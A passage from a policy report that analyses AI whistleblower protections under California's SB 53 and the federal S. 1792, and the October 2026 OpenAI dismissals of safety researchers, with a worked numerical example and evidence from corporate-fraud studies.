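Under SB 53 he would have had only two indirect routes to protection. He could have tried to show reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken its published safety framework, for instance by failing to maintain promised access controls, but this would have depended on how precisely the company had written its promises. He could also have argued that the weakness created a catastrophic risk, but he would have had to connect the possible theft to a single incident on the scale that SB 53 requires, which would have been difficult for a model of GPT-4's abilities. The vulnerability would not itself have been a critical safety incident, because unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

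Even if he had had a suitable argument, it would still have been unclear whether someone who has left the company is a covered employee and whether a Senate subcommittee is a "federal authority".

### Three gaps that supporters want to close

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bill, but in August 2026 they named three ways in which it does not fit the AI industry.

The first concerns agreements that silence employees before they report anything. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a protected disclosure, but not from asking staff to sign one. An employee who doesn't know that a clause is void, or who fears the cost of proving it in court, may stay silent anyway. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found this effect, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Under the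 SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers, which OpenAI staff relied on in their 2024 complaint, imposing such an agreement is itself a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already goes further than the federal bill by forbidding frontier developers from adopting agreements that block covered employees' reports.

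The second gap is that the bill protects only people whom a company pays. Labs also rely on academics and other outside testers who work without pay, and can cut off a tester's access for finding something inconvenient. Gitau and colleagues add that the bill leaves out the staff of independent evaluators, the outside organisations that companies allow to test their models. A researcher at one of these organisations might see that a lab had reported only its favourable test results, but the bill would not stop the lab from retaliating, because the lab does not employ the researcher. They propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

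The history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that this worry matters in practice. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress changed the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later held that it also protected contractors' employees.

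The third gap is equity. The bill promises double back pay but does not say whether shares count as pay, and courts have disagreed about how to treat shares that an employee has not yet fully earned. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Double back pay for one lost year would come to about $1.1 million if a court counted the equity, and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it did not. Employees can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, which gives the company another way to punish them. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the bill could solve part of the problem by listing the cancellation of equity as a form of retaliation.

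Another weakness of the bill is that it sets no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose penalties of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation, or up to $5 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. The maximum under California's law is $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### The case against the bill

The main objection to laws of this kind is that they could expose trade secrets. OnLabor accepts that legislators must weigh this risk against the value of disclosure, and concludes that the federal bill protects employers' legitimate interests. The bill's limits on who may receive a report support that view, because nobody gains a right to publish company secrets or give them to a competitor. However, the bill does not require members of Congress to keep what they learn confidential, and a company might reasonably worry about an employee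 sending details of an unfixed security flaw to a political office.

Employers could also object to the bill's breadth. Its definition of AI excludes common products such as word processors but otherwise covers most machine learning, and the bill applies to using AI as well as developing it. A bank or hospital that used AI could face claims under a law whose supporters mostly talk about frontier labs. The California trade groups that called "specific and substantial danger" too vague could say the same of the federal phrase. Existing case law partly answers that objection, but it doesn't help with "appropriately respond", which the bill leaves undefined, so employers and whistleblowers have the same reason to want clearer wording there.

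### What Congress has done with it

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, shows no later action. It lists six co-sponsors, one more than at the start, but only one of them sits on the 23-member committee. Republican Jay Obernolte of California is the main sponsor of a companion bill in the House, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

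The bill has progressed slowly despite organised support. In June 2025, 22 groups signed a letter backing it. The signatories that Grassley's office listed include the National Employment Law Project, the Secure AI Project and the National Decency Coalition, which rarely support the same causes. But the bill competes with many others. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026.

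Grassley and Coons then proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as SA 6115, one of more than 200 amendments that senators filed on 24 June, with the standard note "ordered to lie on the table". This means that a senator could call up the amendment, not that the Senate had debated or rejected it.

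By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment had therefore apparently not received a vote by then, and what happened to it afterwards is unclear.

In the August article, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment strengthens the federal approach by extending protection to contractors. The 2025 bill already names independent contractors, so the amendment cannot have added them. The July analysis also lists contractors among those the original bill protects, and three of its four writers also wrote the August article. The August claim would be correct only if the amendment covers a wider group, such as employees of a firm that has a contract with a lab.

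### Other federal drafts and the states' laws

Obernolte, the sponsor of the House whistleblower bill, also helped write a proposal that could weaken California's protections. On 4 June 2026 he and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

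A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and create national standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection that state attorneys general could still enforce. Roll Call notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and overriding it. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, much as they do under SB 53, and the draft uses the same thresholds for catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues call its whistleblower section a step forward only "to an extent".

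California's general whistleblower statute would probably survive the draft's override of state laws, because it does not specifically regulate AI, but employees could no longer use it to report breaches of SB 53 if SB 53's duties had lapsed. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) had already argued that overriding state laws would remove the safety standards on which whistleblowers rely. Equally demanding federal standards would ease the problem. They would also fill a gap in S. 1792, because a company that violated its safety framework would then be breaking federal law. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms.

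Trahan has since separately proposed the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to consider the act in September, with new wording prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version of the act with two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections could remain in force alongside them.

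It is unclear whether the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act includes whistleblower protections, but all three could still change what employees can report and to whom. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so an employee could report a release that went ahead without it. The FRONTIER Act would add fewer breaches to report because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a worried researcher could talk to an official with technical knowledge on site. A researcher fired for talking to that official would still need S. 1792, or a state law such as California's, to challenge the dismissal.

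## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 and the credibility of in-house research

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Both had also worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

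### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company replied on 9 October that the researchers had violated clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

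In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each describes a different situation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while the work went on, and he tried to follow the rules that existed.
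- Balesni was seeking commitments from several AI companies to keep their models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and the whistleblower advocates Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, report his claim that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
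- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also deny leaking concerns about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published an article on the subject on 1 September.

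The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to talk to METR but forbidden him to share certain documents. The company's case is stronger if he broke a clear written rule, and weaker if the rules were unsettled, as the letter says. Outsiders have seen neither the rules nor the documents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but the company has not said what the researchers shared or with whom. It is unclear whether any of the three has taken legal action.

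### How the law applies

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, commenting before the researchers had given their side, said he had no firm opinion on the firings. He said California law protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not those who report to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably should not be one.

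SB 53 did not protect Korbak for what he told METR, however serious the danger, because METR is a private organisation. The federal bill would not help him either, because it does not list independent evaluators as authorised recipients. The 2024 Right to Warn letter had called for companies to provide a channel to an independent expert organisation, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill created one.

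Balesni might have a better argument, because the law protects some internal reports. He would have to show that he reported a breach of law or a catastrophic risk internally, and that the report contributed to his dismissal. He says OpenAI gave his contact with outsiders as the reason, which would not support that claim. Wang's account does not include a report of danger.

In the same week as the dismissals, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The law would have protected an employee who gave Bonta's office evidence of a breach of SB 53, but not one who gave the same evidence to METR.

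### Should the law protect reports to evaluators?

There are good reasons for Bullock's limit. A description of a lab's infrastructure could help someone steal its models, and a private organisation may have weaker security than the lab. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in September that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. Evaluators may also work with competing companies, and a careless one could pass one lab's secrets to another. Because anyone can set up an AI safety organisation, a law would have to specify which ones may receive confidential material.

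Turner, Scorah and Koch object to letting OpenAI decide what outsiders learn. They point out that Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea on 12 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. By their account, OpenAI fired the three researchers two days later. They also criticise the company for revealing its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and for keeping at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

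Their argument matters for the credibility of evaluations as well as for the three researchers. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days of access after the break-in, and critics said that METR received too little time and information. An evaluator with limited time and information depends on employees to explain what it is looking at and what it has missed. If those employees fear dismissal for saying too much, a favourable report is less reassuring.

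The case for protection is strongest for employees who share information with evaluators the company has already admitted under a confidentiality agreement. A law limited to such disclosures would avoid most of the security objections, since the company would have chosen the recipient. It might have helped Korbak, depending on what he shared, but probably not Balesni, whose work involved a wider group of outsiders.

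OpenAI could settle part of the dispute without any new law. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to state how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continued access. They worry that it will use their dismissal as a reason to restrict METR. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 31 October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

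The lack of explanation may do harm whichever side is right. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. If OpenAI had good security reasons, it may also have had legal or privacy reasons for not publishing them. But employees who cannot tell what the three did wrong may avoid conduct that the company would have allowed. According to the letter, staff could disagree openly and 394 of them had signed a petition on pacing AI development, which suggests that OpenAI had been fairly tolerant before the dismissals.

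### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

A few weeks earlier, another researcher had reached Congress without using any protected channel. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity, and wrote on X on 8 September that those developing AI sincerely think it could "kill us all" before the decade ends. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes a broader response than the one to earlier warnings from lab staff, including from lawmakers who seldom take a strong part in AI debates.

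SB 53 would not have protected Coxon's post, because he addressed it to the public. It might not have protected him if he had reported confidentially to the Attorney General either. He was making a general forecast and accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, but the law protects only reports of a specific danger or a legal violation. A confidential report also could not have caused the same public reaction.

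Coxon's warning was credible partly because he gave it despite a financial reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo had a similar reason in 2024, when he put his OpenAI equity at risk. Two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed Coxon under their own names. Their support is good evidence that serious people at the company hold this belief, but weaker evidence of how free they are to contradict their employer. Anthropic itself warned of "existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

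A sincere forecast can also be wrong. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. Lawmakers could not settle that disagreement by looking at a document, as they could if an employee had reported a skipped safety test.

### What an employer controls besides punishment

Employers also influence in-house research in ways that whistleblower laws barely affect.

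| What the employer controls | What a whistleblower law changes |
|---|---|
| Punishment for disclosure | Forbids it if the content and the recipient qualify |
| Approval of publications | Gives no right to publish, but may protect an employee who reports an illegal false statement |
| Choice of research questions | Nothing |
| Staff, computing power and time | Nothing, unless the company breaks a legal duty, such as a promise in its safety framework |
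| Pay tied to the company's value | May compensate someone who suffers retaliation, but leaves staff with a stake in the company's success |

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). A law against retaliation would not have let him publish more. Outsiders who read the resulting papers see only what the company approved, even if every sentence in them is true.

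A company's decisions about resources can prevent a test from being run, which leaves employees with no result to report. After leaving OpenAI, Leike wrote that the company should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI later broke up another group, which it had created in 2024 to promote its mission of making AI benefit humanity, and moved its seven employees to other teams (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). A company can have sensible reasons for reorganising its staff.

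Equity can affect researchers' judgement even when nobody threatens them. An employee whose savings depend on the share price loses money if an alarming result delays a product. Brundage described a different bias among outsiders, who he said often dismiss urgent claims from the industry as hype. He hoped to be more effective at a non-profit. Legal protection would not solve either problem, because the researcher would still work for the company and own part of it.

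### A numerical example

Whistleblower protection can still change what outsiders should conclude when lab staff speak or stay silent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 labs are hiding a serious problem.

Without protection, staff speak out at 10% of the 200 labs with a problem and at 0.2% of the 800 without one. That gives 20 correct warnings and about 1.6 false ones, so when staff give a warning, there is a 93% chance that the lab has a problem. Staff stay silent at about 978 labs, of which 180 have a problem. The chance of a problem at a silent lab is therefore 18%, only slightly lower than the 20% an outsider would have assumed without this information.

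With protection, staff speak out at 60% of the labs with a problem and at 5% of the others. There are now 120 correct warnings and 40 false ones, so a warning means a 75% chance of a problem. Staff stay silent at the other 840 labs, 80 of which have a problem, so silence still means about a 10% chance of one.

| | Staff speak if there is a problem | Staff speak if there is none | Chance of a problem after a warning | Chance of a problem after silence |
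|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 10% | 0.2% | 93% | 18% |
| With protection | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| With protection, but the labs never look for half of the problems | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |

Each warning becomes weaker evidence of a problem because speaking out is less risky. When speaking out could end a career, few people do it without strong evidence. Protection encourages people with weaker evidence too, and in this example false warnings increase 25-fold while correct ones increase sixfold. If both had increased sixfold, the chance that a warning pointed to a real problem would still have been 93%.

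When employees are protected, their silence is more reassuring because fear is less likely to explain it. If outsiders know that most employees would have reported a serious problem, the lack of reports is some evidence that there wasn't one. Protection also reveals 100 more problems, but it produces about 38 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if investigating a false alarm is a small burden compared with missing a real danger, but less so if each false alarm delays a useful product or exposes a trade secret.

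The last row of the table covers the case where the company controls the research. Staff cannot report problems that nobody has looked for. If the labs never look for half of the problems, staff speak out at only 30% of the labs that have a problem, and a lab where staff stay silent has a 16% chance of having one. This removes most of the reassurance that legal protection provided, even though the law is the same.

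The example also assumes that outsiders can see whether any employee has spoken up. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the Attorney General may learn something from the absence of reports about a lab, but readers of the lab's papers cannot tell whether anyone has made one. The public benefits only if officials act on the reports, or if the risk of being reported makes companies more honest. The second effect could be large, since it would reduce the number of hidden problems, but it depends on employees trusting the law enough to use it.

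### Evidence from corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Insiders therefore found things that the official watchdogs had missed, but they often suffered for it. Of the employees the study could identify by name, 82% had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

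Financial rewards seem to have led more employees to report fraud. In health care, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and federal law lets a whistleblower sue over false bills and keep part of what the government recovers. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that more people may come forward if a ban on retaliation is combined with a reward. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers one. A bill before the New York City Council, where Coxon agreed to testify on 5 October, would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies, according to The Straits Times.

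The study does not provide the figures needed for the invented example. It covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how often employees stayed silent about the others, and it does not measure how often employees at honest companies raise false alarms. Fraud is also easier to confirm than most AI risks because it leaves financial records that investigators can check. The findings apply best to AI employees who report something similar, such as a skipped test, a concealed incident or a false statement about a result. They are a poor guide to forecasts like Coxon's, because researchers can see the same evidence and honestly disagree about the danger.
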